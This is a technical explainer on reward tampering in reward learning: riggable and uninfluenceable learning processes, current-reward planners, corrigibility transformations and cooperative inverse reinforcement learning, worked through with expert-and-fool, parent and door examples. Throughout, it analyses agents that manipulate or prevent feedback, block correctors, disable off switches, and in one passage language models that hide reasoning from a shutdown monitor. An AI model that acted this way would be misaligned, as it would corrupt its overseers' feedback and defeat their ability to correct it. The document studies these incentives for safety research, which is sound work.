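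Armstrong and colleagues call riggability "akin to" a feedback tampering incentive, but riggability means that the agent can influence the conclusion, while an incentive means that it gains by doing so. If diamonds are easy enough to find that p is above the threshold, the process is just as riggable, but the face-value learner leaves the fool alone. Riggability also covers influence that a designer would welcome. If the agent can choose whether to ask the user for a correction, the expected conclusion depends on its policy, so the process is riggable even if the agent does ask.

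### Choosing an action that is worse by every standard

An agent with a riggable learning process may pick the reward function that is easiest to satisfy. It may also accept a loss under every candidate reward function to get the one it prefers.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows.

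| Action | Value by the banker function | Value by the doctor function | Function the child ends up with | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions. The child still asks the mother, because it compares 9 under the banker function with 1 under the doctor function. Each number is correct under its own function, but comparing them doesn't measure anything the parents would recognize as success.

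Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing the value of an unriggable learning process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. They also prove that, for any riggable process, replacing the candidate reward functions with certain others, while leaving the rest of the learning rule unchanged, makes such a policy optimal. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with one set of reward functions and fail badly with another. That matters in reward modeling, where designers use a learned reward because they don't know the right function in advance.

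Visiting the fool is nearly a sacrifice of this kind. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock is worth 1 if the user wants rocks and 0 if the user wants diamonds. Suppose the agent instead tosses a coin and either collects two rocks or looks for a diamond and then collects a rock. That plan is worth 1.5 on average if the user wants rocks and 0.125 if the user wants diamonds. It is better on average whatever the user wants, but not with certainty, because the search for a diamond may fail.

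### Uninfluenceable learning and two truthful experts

A stronger requirement is that the agent should learn its reward function in the way one learns a fact. Armstrong had described the idea in an earlier forum post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, as learning whose outcome depends only on some outside fact that the agent can't control. In the 2020 paper, a process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment μ, and the process does nothing more than apply that rule to what the agent has found out about μ:

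P(R | h_n) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h_n).

The history appears only in the last term, as evidence about the environment. The agent's actions can change how much it knows, but not which reward function is right.

We can get an uninfluenceable process by replacing the fool with a second expert who also tells the truth. The diagram, including the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2, doesn't change, but both experts now report Θ^H. The probability of ending with "rock" is 0.5 whichever expert the agent plans to visit, and once one of them has said "diamond", so will the other. The rule η selects the reward function that matches what the user wants. The agent has nothing to gain from either visit, and it looks for diamonds when the user wants diamonds. A learner that takes all feedback at face value is harmless here because all the feedback is true.

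This depends on the experts being right, not just sincere. Suppose the second expert is sincere but misunderstands the user 20% of the time, and the agent already knows from the first expert that the user wants diamonds. With ten actions and p = 0.25, looking for diamonds throughout earns 2.5 on average. Asking the second expert first leaves nine actions, each worth 1 if he mistakenly says "rock" and 0.25 if he doesn't, for an average of 9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 3.6. If he answers correctly, the agent does better by asking again, so it can exploit honest errors by repeating the question until he says "rock", without deceiving anyone.

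### Unriggable but still open to manipulation

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. This follows from averaging the formula above over all the histories that a policy might produce. Before the agent looks for evidence, it can't expect that evidence to move its beliefs about the environment in one direction, so the average of P(μ | h_n) for each environment μ equals its prior probability. The averaged formula therefore doesn't depend on the policy.

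An unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the example of the parents shows. If the four combinations of answers are equally likely, the mother's answer gives no information about the father's. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it concludes with certainty that the banker function is right. This environment is one of the two still possible after her answer, so η must assign the banker function to this environment with probability 1. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father, η must assign the doctor function to this environment with probability 1. No η can do both, so the process is influenceable, and the right career in this environment isn't settled until the child picks a parent.

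Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that matches it in the probability of every observation and in the expected reward function after every history. An agent therefore behaves the same way whichever process it maximizes. The equivalence can be rather artificial, though. In one such process for the independent parents, the right reward when both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The averages come out right, but this reward doesn't match how any parent would describe the child's career.

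Armstrong gives a more intuitive equivalent in a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. A ghost with a firm opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child approaches. The child sees the same answers with the same probabilities as before, but the answers now have a single cause that doesn't depend on whom it asks. The two cases differ once the child learns something new. If it reads the ghost's diary, its expectations about both parents change together, and the process stays unriggable. If there is no ghost and the child reads in the mother's diary that she favors banking, it knows she will say "banker" while the father's answer is still an even bet, so it can now influence the outcome by choosing her. Armstrong concludes that an unriggable process that isn't uninfluenceable is unstable, since extra true information tends to make it riggable, which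 is a serious weakness in a system that keeps learning about its users.

An agent can have an incentive to tamper with an unriggable process even without extra information. In an example from the 2020 paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. The agent is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggability doesn't rule this out because it constrains only the probability of each reward function, and the swap changes which reward function goes with which side.

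### What a learning agent does in practice

The calculations so far assume an agent that knows all the probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning, in which an agent estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. They put the child and its parents in a grid world of twelve squares, with money on one square (worth 10 to a banker), a stethoscope on another (worth 1 to a doctor), and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The agent asks a parent by walking to them, and the father is nearer. If it asks neither, its reward is an even mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions.

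They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose reward function is the one it would have ended up with by following a fixed default policy. Here the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the right reward function was always the one she would name. They explain the idea with an envelope. If we tell an agent to maximize whatever reward somebody will have written in an envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If we tell it to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, it can still write something, but this gives it no information about what would have been there.

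| Parents' answers | Type of process | Standard agent: reward it expects | Standard agent: reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations equally likely | Unriggable, not uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

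In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but must walk over and hear her say it before the answer counts. It therefore takes five steps to reach the money instead of one, which is worse under both reward functions. In the second row, the agent knows that both parents will say "doctor" and avoids them, because the money still counts for half until someone tells it so. It expects a reward of 4.9 and does nothing for the person it was supposed to serve. This is feedback prevention: the parents are truthful in the sense that they agree, but the agent can still rig the process by not asking. In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer, which goes wrong whenever he and the mother disagree.

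These agents learn about only 36 states, and the experimenters chose the mother as the standard, so the results illustrate the theory more than they test it. They do show that an agent can learn this behavior by ordinary trial and error, without representing manipulation as a goal.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone has to choose the default policy, and the agent has to work out what would have happened under it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) takes a more general approach. It presents several earlier proposals, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, as ways to train an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through a part of the world it shouldn't control. In the example with the fool, that part would be the feedback.

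Uninfluenceable learning is hard to combine with correcting the agent as it goes, which is the point of online reward modeling. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers would have to define a great deal rigorously in advance, such as what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. They leave open whether any compromise process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify. The threshold calculation is a useful complement to the formal test because an online process will probably fail the test, and the practical question is then how much the agent would gain by exploiting that failure.

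### Comparing the two formalisms

The expert-and-fool example and the riggability test come from different formalisms, so applying the test to the example assumes that the two formalisms describe the same thing. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong argues that they nearly do. His learning process corresponds to the reward model in the influence diagram, since both take the record so far and return a reward function. His environment corresponds to the workings of the world and the human preferences Θ^H taken together. The match is even closer for uninfluenceable processes, where his environment and the rule η together correspond to the world and Θ^H together. The individual members of these pairs don't match, because his environment contains some information that the diagram puts into Θ^H.

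In the 2020 paper, a reward function scores a complete history, using the conclusion the learning process has reached by the end, but each reward in the influence diagram uses the feedback available at that step. Armstrong reconciles the two by letting reward functions score partial histories as well.

Scoring an agent step by step rather than at the end can change its plan, as the two-action example shows. Suppose the user wants diamonds, but the agent collects a rock and then asks the fool. Under step-by-step scoring, the rock earns nothing, because the latest feedback is still "diamond" when the agent collects it. Under scoring at the end, the rock earns 1, because by then the feedback is "rock". The threshold of (n − 1)/n is the same under both kinds of scoring, but an agent scored step by step has to corrupt the feedback before it does the easy work, while an agent scored at the end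 can do the easy work first and corrupt the feedback later. Anyone monitoring for tampering would need to know which kind of scoring the system uses.

In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey, who helped develop the theory of control incentives, suggested how to express the two properties in terms of causal inference. He guessed that uninfluenceability resembles a requirement that the feedback has no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while the weaker property requires only that the average effect is zero. The independent parents fit this well if we treat the choice of parent as the cause. When the parents agree, asking the mother instead of the father changes nothing. When they disagree, it changes the answer from doctor to banker in one environment and from banker to doctor in the other, and since the two environments are equally likely, the effects cancel. The mother's diary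 rules out one of these environments, so the effects no longer cancel.

The vocabulary has since been applied to more than learning processes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a setting "uninfluenceable" if, under every policy, people's own reward functions develop as they would have if the agent had done nothing. An agent in such a setting could still ask the fool, because his answer changes what the reward model has learned but not the user's wish for diamonds.

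## Agents that plan with their current reward estimate

A face-value learner visits the fool because the fool's answer will set the standard for its later work. Uninfluenceable learning removes that incentive by changing how the system learns its reward function. A current-reward planner keeps the same reward model but uses it differently. It judges the whole future by the reward estimate it has now, so it gains nothing from a more convenient estimate later. Everitt and Hutter call this a "current-RF agent", where RF stands for reward function.

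### Scoring the future with one parameter

At step t, a current-reward planner does the following:

1. It infers a reward parameter from the feedback so far, Θ_t^R = RM(D_1, …, D_t).
2. It simulates the states S_{t+1}, …, S_m that would follow from each possible plan.
3. It scores all of those states with Θ_t^R and adds up the scores.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, receives the feedback D_{t+1}, and repeats the procedure with the updated parameter.

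A face-value learner maximizes the expected sum of R(S_k; Θ_k^R) over future steps k, while a current-reward planner maximizes the expected sum of R(S_k; Θ_t^R). The planner compares all actions using the same estimate, Θ_t^R, so its calculation leaves out any gain from influencing the feedback. It also can't influence Θ_t^R, because D_1 to D_t all come before A_t.

The planner must be able to compute the reward any imagined state would earn, without visiting it. Everitt and Hutter call this "query access" and think it is often feasible, since the reward function is usually a computer program. They warn against substituting a predictor learned from past rewards, as many agents that plan with a model of the world do. If such an agent happens to tamper a few times, the predictor learns to assign high reward to tampering and the agent starts to plan for it, whereas there is no reason to expect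 the current reward function to score tampering highly.

The idea is older than reward modeling. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it for Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent that modifies itself only when its present utility function shows a strict gain will never modify that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give an example of what this rule prevents. Their chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent that judges the future by its future utility function will use the bug, but one that judges by its present utility function won't, because doing so wins no games.

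### A separate agent at each step

Because the parameter changes as feedback arrives, a current-reward planner may abandon its plans. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that is first rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, and later for diamonds only. It pushes rocks into the goal area, then pushes them out again to make room for diamonds. This time inconsistency (TI) also occurs in agents whose goals stay fixed but whose preference for early over late rewards shifts with time. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use game theory to show that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows it has this problem.

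The influence diagram represents time inconsistency by giving each action to a different agent. Agent 1 chooses A_1, and its utility nodes R_2^1 and R_3^1 score the states S_2 and S_3 with the reward parameter learned from D_1. Agent 2 chooses A_2, and its utility node R_3^2 scores S_3 with the reward parameter learned from D_1 and D_2. The superscript indicates the agent. Both agents are the same machine at different times, but they may have different objectives.

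*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a similar account without a diagram by making the agent's goal part of the state of the world. The best policy for one goal then depends on what the agent will do after its goal changes, so the paper defines optimal behavior as an equilibrium among the policies for all possible goals.

The designers still have to decide what agent 1 should assume about agent 2. A TI-considering planner takes into account that later feedback will change its later actions. A TI-ignoring planner chooses A_1 as though its current reward estimate would also guide every later action.

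### The planner that foresees its correction

A TI-considering planner works backwards from the end of the episode. For every state and reward parameter it might have at the last action, it finds the best action according to that parameter. It then moves back one step, takes those later choices as given, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the present.

The arrow from D_2 to agent 1's rewards is gone, but a longer path remains:

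A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3^1.

The first action affects the state, which affects the human's feedback, D_2. The feedback changes agent 2's standard and therefore its action, A_2, which affects the next state. Agent 1 scores that state by its own earlier standard. Although the path passes through A_2, that action belongs to another agent, so the second rule doesn't reduce agent 1's incentive over D_2 to an incentive for information. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive over the feedback.

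Further feedback never helps agent 1, whether it is true or false. If no new feedback arrives, agent 2 has the same standard as agent 1 and picks the action that is best by it. If new feedback changes the parameter, agent 2 picks the action that is best by a different standard, and that action can score no higher by agent 1's standard.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a grid world in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their feedback. At first the agent runs from both. If the expert catches it first, it stops running from him, because he would only repeat his feedback, but it keeps running from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it runs only from the expert.

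The agent resists only changes that would affect its behavior. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) finds this pattern in a simulated agent that can build a successor with a different reward function. The agent avoids creating a successor whose choices would no longer maximize the original function, and it has an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt that function.

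TI-considering planning is useful protection for an agent whose goal is already right. Everitt and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of modification and judges them by its current utility function, as a TI-considering planner does. In online reward modeling, however, the agent starts with a poor estimate, and the same protection hinders the people who are supposed to improve that estimate. Everitt and Hutter therefore see advantages in both kinds of planner when the threat is direct tampering with the reward function, but they reject the TI-considering kind for reward modeling.

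### The planner that ignores its correction

Analyzing a TI-ignoring planner requires two diagrams. The one above shows what will happen, and the other shows what the planner assumes. In the second diagram, agent 1 also controls A_2, and every state is scored with the parameter learned from D_1.

In that second diagram, the information link from D_2 to A_2 is superfluous. Once the planner has observed D_1 and S_2, the new feedback gives it no further information about rewards that depend only on D_1 and S_3. Deleting the link leaves no path from D_2 to any of agent 1's rewards, so the planner has no incentive to skew or prevent the feedback.

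A TI-ignoring planner also has no incentive to protect the feedback. Everitt and Hutter note that if the tiles that set the reward weights lie on the shortest route to a rock, it will walk across them and reverse its goals. It won't repair a broken feedback channel or seek out the expert. In the grid world with the expert and the fool, it wanders until it happens to meet one of them, and it usually learns the right weights only because the expert is easier to run into.

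An agent that plans with its current reward estimate may also do things that later feedback can't undo. Everitt and Hutter imagine a planner that can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. The planner can predict that the user will want no more than a million diamonds, but it starts the process anyway because its current estimate assigns reward to every diamond. It accepts the user's later correction, but the process keeps making diamonds.

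A designer could train the reward model to give low scores to plans that take control away from people, but the model must learn this before the agent comes up with such a plan. Everitt and Hutter therefore say that training the reward model should take priority over optimizing the policy. They also mention recursive reward modeling, in which previously trained agents help the user evaluate the new one. It is an open question whether a reward model can cover enough of the important cases in a complicated environment.

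### A blocked door

The following example is not from the literature. It reuses the numbers from the expert-and-fool calculation, in which the agent can always get a rock, a search finds a diamond 25% of the time, and an item earns 1 if it matches the parameter used to score it. The agent now has three actions. The feedback so far is "rock", but the user wants diamonds.

The expert will arrive after the agent's first action and say "diamond", in time for his answer to affect the reward for that action. If the agent uses that action to block the door, he never gets in. The agent can predict what he would say, but the reward model uses only the answers people have given.

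Blocking the door gives no immediate reward and leaves two actions for collecting rocks, so every agent values it at 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The agents differ in how they value leaving the door alone.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to serve | Value of blocking | Best value without blocking | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value learner | the latest parameter at each step | the latest parameter | 2 | 0.75 | blocks the door |
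| TI-considering planner | "rock" | the latest parameter | 2 | 1 | blocks the door |
| TI-ignoring planner | "rock" | "rock" | 2 | 3 | collects a rock |

The face-value learner predicts that only diamonds will count after the expert's correction, so its best alternative is three diamond searches worth 0.25 each. The TI-considering planner would get 1 for collecting a rock now, but the corrected agent would then search for diamonds, which are worth nothing under the planner's current estimate. The TI-ignoring planner plans to collect three rocks, but the expert corrects it after the first, and it spends its other two actions searching for diamonds. The user gets one unwanted rock and, on average, half a diamond. Either of the other agents would deliver two unwanted rocks.

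The face-value learner and the TI-considering planner block the door for different reasons, so they can act differently if diamonds are easier to find. If the probability of finding one is p, the face-value learner compares 2 with 3p, so it lets the expert in once p exceeds two thirds. The TI-considering planner compares 2 with 1 whatever p is, so it would block the door even if every search succeeded and the correction would lose no reward by the new standard. In that case it behaves worse than the face-value learner it was meant to improve on.

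The TI-considering planner does better if the reward estimate is already right. Suppose the estimate favors diamonds, the user does want diamonds, and the fool is on his way. The TI-considering planner values blocking the door at 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and leaving it open at 0.25, so it keeps the fool out. The TI-ignoring planner also values blocking at 0.5, but it values leaving the door open at 0.75, so it starts searching. The fool comes in and says "rock", and the agent spends its other two actions on rocks.

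The TI-ignoring planner also leaves the door open only because closing it takes an action. If closing it took no extra action, the planner would be indifferent, and if the open door were in its way, the planner would close it.

### Three assumptions

The 2021 journal version of Everitt and Hutter's paper makes three assumptions about the reward function. If any of them fails, a TI-ignoring planner may have an incentive to influence its feedback.

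**The reward function is private.** The environment may respond to the reward parameter only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if another party can read the parameter. Suppose a trading partner inspects the agent's code and signs a contract only if the agent's reward function favors keeping it. The agent may then gain from getting a different parameter, even as judged by its current reward estimate. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from D_2 to S_3, which creates the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → S_3 → R_3^1 without passing through any later action. Everitt and Hutter refer here to open-source game theory, which studies players who can read each other's source code.

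**The reward function is uninformative about transitions.** Under this assumption, feedback can tell the agent what people want but not how the world works. Suppose a user starts to penalize moving rocks because the floor near the goal area can't bear their weight. The correction tells the agent something about the floor, which helps it choose A_2 even as judged by its old reward estimate. The information link from D_2 to A_2 is then no longer superfluous, and the planner has a use for the feedback. The assumption must often fail, because people's reactions usually depend on facts the agent doesn't know. The failure is fairly mild, because the planner wants the feedback to be informative and has no reason to falsify it, though it might still pester people for corrections or provoke them.

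**Rewards are state-based.** The current reward parameter must score the state of the world and give no credit for later values of the parameter or the feedback. This fails if a reward model learns to value five-star ratings in themselves and those ratings are also its training data. The current estimate then gives the agent a reason to extract five-star ratings from people, so planning with it offers no protection. Hudson calls a goal "basic" if it places no value on which goal the agent has, and limits the paper's main theorem to basic goals.

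The 2016 paper on self-modification has an earlier version of the first and third conditions. It assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about what it will observe nor its utility function depends on the modifications it has made to itself.

### Getting a learning algorithm to ignore corrections

A designer can explicitly program a TI-ignoring planner, but most reinforcement learning agents don't follow an explicit planning procedure, and whether they learn to anticipate corrections depends on the training algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a related case, in which something may override the action an agent has chosen. A correction has a similar effect on a current-reward planner, because its later actions differ from those in its present plan.

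Whether an agent learns to anticipate overrides depends on how its algorithm evaluates actions or policies. When Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value, it assumes the agent will take the best available next action. A Sarsa variant that the paper calls Virtual Sarsa assumes a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. Neither accounts for overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually carried out, and evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, so both learn to anticipate overrides.

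Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves would then be random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm could avoid both mistakes only if the designer chose which interventions it should treat as overrides and which as ordinary events. For feedback, the designer would want the agent to ignore the effects of the expert's visit and anticipate those of the fool's, so the designer needs a way to tell the two visits apart.

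Q-learning ignores changes to the agent's later actions, but it doesn't turn a face-value learner into a current-reward planner, because it still optimizes whatever reward the agent receives. This is why the Q-learning agents that Armstrong and colleagues trained could rig their learning process.

A TI-ignoring planner also plans with false beliefs about its own future. Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may learn the TI-considering view by accident, because that view is accurate. Hudson tries to avoid this weakness with a goal that requires no false beliefs. The agent can refuse a correction without penalty. For each action, it immediately receives a reward equal to the value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all corrections. It also gets a small bonus δ for accepting them. Later events don't affect this reward.

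In the example with the door, collecting a rock and refusing the correction is worth 3 under the original goal, and blocking the door is worth 2. Under the new goal, collecting a rock and accepting the correction is worth 3 + δ, which is more than any alternative, so the agent behaves like a TI-ignoring planner even if it knows that the expert will change what it does next. Hudson proves that the transformation works without reducing performance for basic goals, if the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it holds. The transformation produced the intended behavior in grid worlds, and a version written into the prompts of language models sharply reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from shutting them down. But Hudson acknowledges that the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking corrections when doing so doesn't lower its reward, so disrupting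 the feedback channel has to lower the reward at least slightly. Both methods have this weakness in the door example.

### Feedback that a safe policy would have received

Everitt and Hutter also describe a counterfactual variant, which applies the idea of a default policy to reward modeling. The designers choose a safe policy, and the agent uses everything it has observed, including real feedback, to work out what people would have said if that policy had been acting. It trains the reward model on this imagined feedback and uses the model to score the states it actually reaches. In the grid world with the expert and the fool, the safe policy stays in the left half of the map, where it can meet only the expert, so the fool's answers never count. Real feedback affects reward only through the agent's later choices, so the agent still has an incentive to get accurate information. In the example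 with the door, suppose the safe policy would have let the expert in. The imagined answer is then "diamond", and the agent leaves the door open because searching three times is worth 0.75 and blocking the door first is worth 0.5. If it couldn't predict the expert's answer, it would have an additional reason to leave the door open.

The agent needs a causal model good enough to answer questions about what would have happened. Everitt and Hutter expect this to take about as much computation as direct learning, where the agent maximizes the human's true reward under uncertainty. They suggest training the safe policy in an isolated simulation, and only to a reasonable level of skill, perhaps below a human's. This limits what the reward model can learn, because a policy with modest skills will not reach many of the situations that a more capable agent creates. For example, people who had only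 watched a cautious robot carry diamonds would have had no occasion to object to a diamond-making process that never stops.

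## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

All the agents in the previous section maximize the output of a reward model, even those that hold its estimate fixed or train it on imagined feedback. A direct learner instead maximizes R(S_t; Θ^H), the reward under the human's real preferences Θ^H. It can't see these preferences, so it uses feedback only as evidence about them. The best-known form of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game between a human and a robot.

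"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm watches someone act, assumes the person acts close to optimally, and infers the reward function that would explain the behavior. This method has two flaws as a way to make robots helpful. First, a robot that adopted the person's reward function as its own would want coffee for itself in the morning. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching well, because a good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

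### The game

In CIRL the human and the robot share one reward function, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a^H and a^R are the two players' actions, and θ is the value of the human preferences Θ^H. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ from a probability distribution that both players know. The human sees θ, but the robot doesn't.
2. Both players see the current state, and each chooses an action.
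3. Both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and each sees what the other did.
4. Chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions, and the players go back to step 2.

The reward counts toward the robot's objective, but the robot never observes it. Its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards.

Because the two players have the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is an explicit part of their objectives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps someone make office supplies. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose that all values of θ are equally likely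 and that the true value is 0.52. A human acting as if the robot didn't exist would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the two have agreed that one item of each kind signals a weak preference, the human makes one of each, worth 1, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. This lowers the reward from the human's items by 0.04 and raises the reward from the robot's by 3.2.

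Finding the best pair of policies is very hard in general when two cooperating players hold private information. In CIRL the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a decision problem with a single decision maker and |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The reduced problem can still be very difficult to solve.

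### The diagram next to that of reward modeling

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw CIRL by adding the human's preferences and actions to the three-step decision process. The circle Θ^H stands for the preferences, as before, and the squares A_1^H and A_2^H stand for the actions. The squares A_1^R and A_2^R stand for the robot's actions, and the human and robot both try to maximize the rewards in the same three diamonds. If we treat the human's actions as the feedback, the diagram has almost the same nodes as the one for reward modeling but different arrows.

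| Connection | Reward modeling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| From preferences to reward | Θ^H → D_t → R_t | Θ^H → R_t |
| From preferences to what the human does | Θ^H → D_t, a fixed random process | Θ^H ⇢ A_t^H, an information link into a decision |
| From what the human does to reward | D_t → R_t, by changing the standard | A_t^H → S_{t+1} → R_{t+1}, by changing the world |
| From what the human does to the agent | D_t ⇢ A_t | A_t^H ⇢ A_{t+1}^R |
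| From reward to the agent | the agent can calculate R_t from the feedback | none |

The difference in the first row removes the tampering path, A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2. In CIRL the standard is Θ^H, and neither player's actions can change it because no arrow enters it.

In the third row, for the first time, the human's actions both provide evidence and change the world. For now, we consider only the evidence and assume that feedback does nothing except provide information.

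### Why biased evidence doesn't help a direct learner

Suppose a direct learner follows a policy π and ends up with data D. It uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability P(Θ^H = θ | D) to each possible preference θ. The average of this probability over all the data that π might produce is

E[P(Θ^H = θ | D) | π] = Σ_d P(d | π) P(θ | d, π) = Σ_d P(θ, d | π) = P(θ | π) = P(Θ^H = θ).

The steps up to P(θ | π) use only the rules of probability. The last step holds because Θ^H has no incoming arrows, so the policy can't affect it. As with any uninfluenceable process, the agent can't plan to move its beliefs in a particular direction.

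In the expert-and-fool example, suppose the agent has not yet asked anyone and considers "rock" and "diamond" equally likely. If it asks the expert, its probability for "rock" is equally likely to become 1 or 0, so the average is still 0.5. If it asks the fool, its probability stays at 0.5 because it knows he would say "rock" whatever the user wanted, whereas a learner that took his answer at face value would move to 1.

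The identity constrains only the average belief, which was not enough to prevent the chess player from swapping its two reward functions before the coin toss. The direct learner cannot make such a swap because its reward comes from Θ^H itself, whatever beliefs its learning process produces.

Everitt and Hutter don't calculate the case in which the preference is unknown at the start, but we can calculate it from their probabilities. The agent has n actions, and a search for a diamond still succeeds 25% of the time.

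| Plan | Expected reward | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect rocks throughout | 0.5n | 1.5 | 5 |
| Look for diamonds throughout | 0.125n | 0.375 | 1.25 |
| Ask the expert, then collect what he names | 0.625(n − 1) | 1.25 | 5.625 |
| Ask the fool, then collect rocks | 0.5(n − 1) | 1 | 4.5 |

The 0.625 is the average of 1, for a user who wants rocks, and 0.25, for a user who wants diamonds. Asking the expert beats guessing when 0.625(n − 1) > 0.5n, that is, when n > 5. Asking the fool is always worse than guessing "rock", because the agent uses an action and learns nothing.

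A direct learner will also protect its sources of evidence. If the line to the expert breaks and takes one action to repair, repairing it and then asking is worth 0.625(n − 2), which is better than guessing when n is greater than 10. A TI-ignoring planner would never make the repair. Everitt and Hutter add that a direct learner considers what it may learn later, so it has a reason to avoid commitments that are hard to reverse. If it gave enough weight to the possibility that the user would want no more than a million diamonds, it would not start the unstoppable diamond-making process.

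### When the robot trusts the wrong source

These results depend on the agent knowing how informative the fool's answers are. This knowledge is the likelihood, P(D_t | S_t, Θ^H), which is the probability of each piece of feedback given the situation and the preferences. The agent never observes Θ^H or its rewards, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience within the model, and the designers have to specify it. One suggestion from the CIRL literature is to assume that people act roughly rationally to get what they want. Everitt and Hutter object that this assumption doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with, since a person who has been fooled or coerced may not appear rational.

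Suppose the designers wrongly tell the agent that the fool is as truthful as the expert. The agent will then visit the fool if he is slightly nearer. He says "rock", the agent becomes certain that the user wants rocks, and it collects them for the rest of the episode. It expected 0.625 per action but gets 0.5 on average, and the visit also wastes an action. If the user wants diamonds, the agent gets nothing, and because it is certain, later evidence can't change its belief.

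Even if the agent allows for mistakes, the fool can outvote the expert by being asked more often. Suppose the designers say that both sources are right 99% of the time and that each answer is independent of the others. One "rock" from the fool and one "diamond" from the expert cancel out, which returns the agent to 50% confidence in each. A second "rock" from the fool makes it 99% confident in "rock".

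The agent in this example is mistaken, but it has no preference for hearing "rock". Before the visit, it believes there is a 50% chance that the fool will say "diamond", so the identity holds under the agent's own beliefs. Someone who knew the fool would predict that the agent's probability for "rock" will rise to 1.

The distinction matters less if the agent learns by trial and error. Designers who can't observe the true reward might train a policy on the expected reward under the agent's updated beliefs. If the likelihood is right, this score equals the true reward on average, by the same reasoning as the identity. If the likelihood treats the fool as truthful, visiting him and then collecting rocks scores n − 1 in every episode, while asking the expert scores 0.625(n − 1) on average. The algorithm will then reinforce visits to the fool, and the agent will behave like the face-value learner.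 So direct learning fully protects an agent only if it plans with its beliefs or its likelihood is right.

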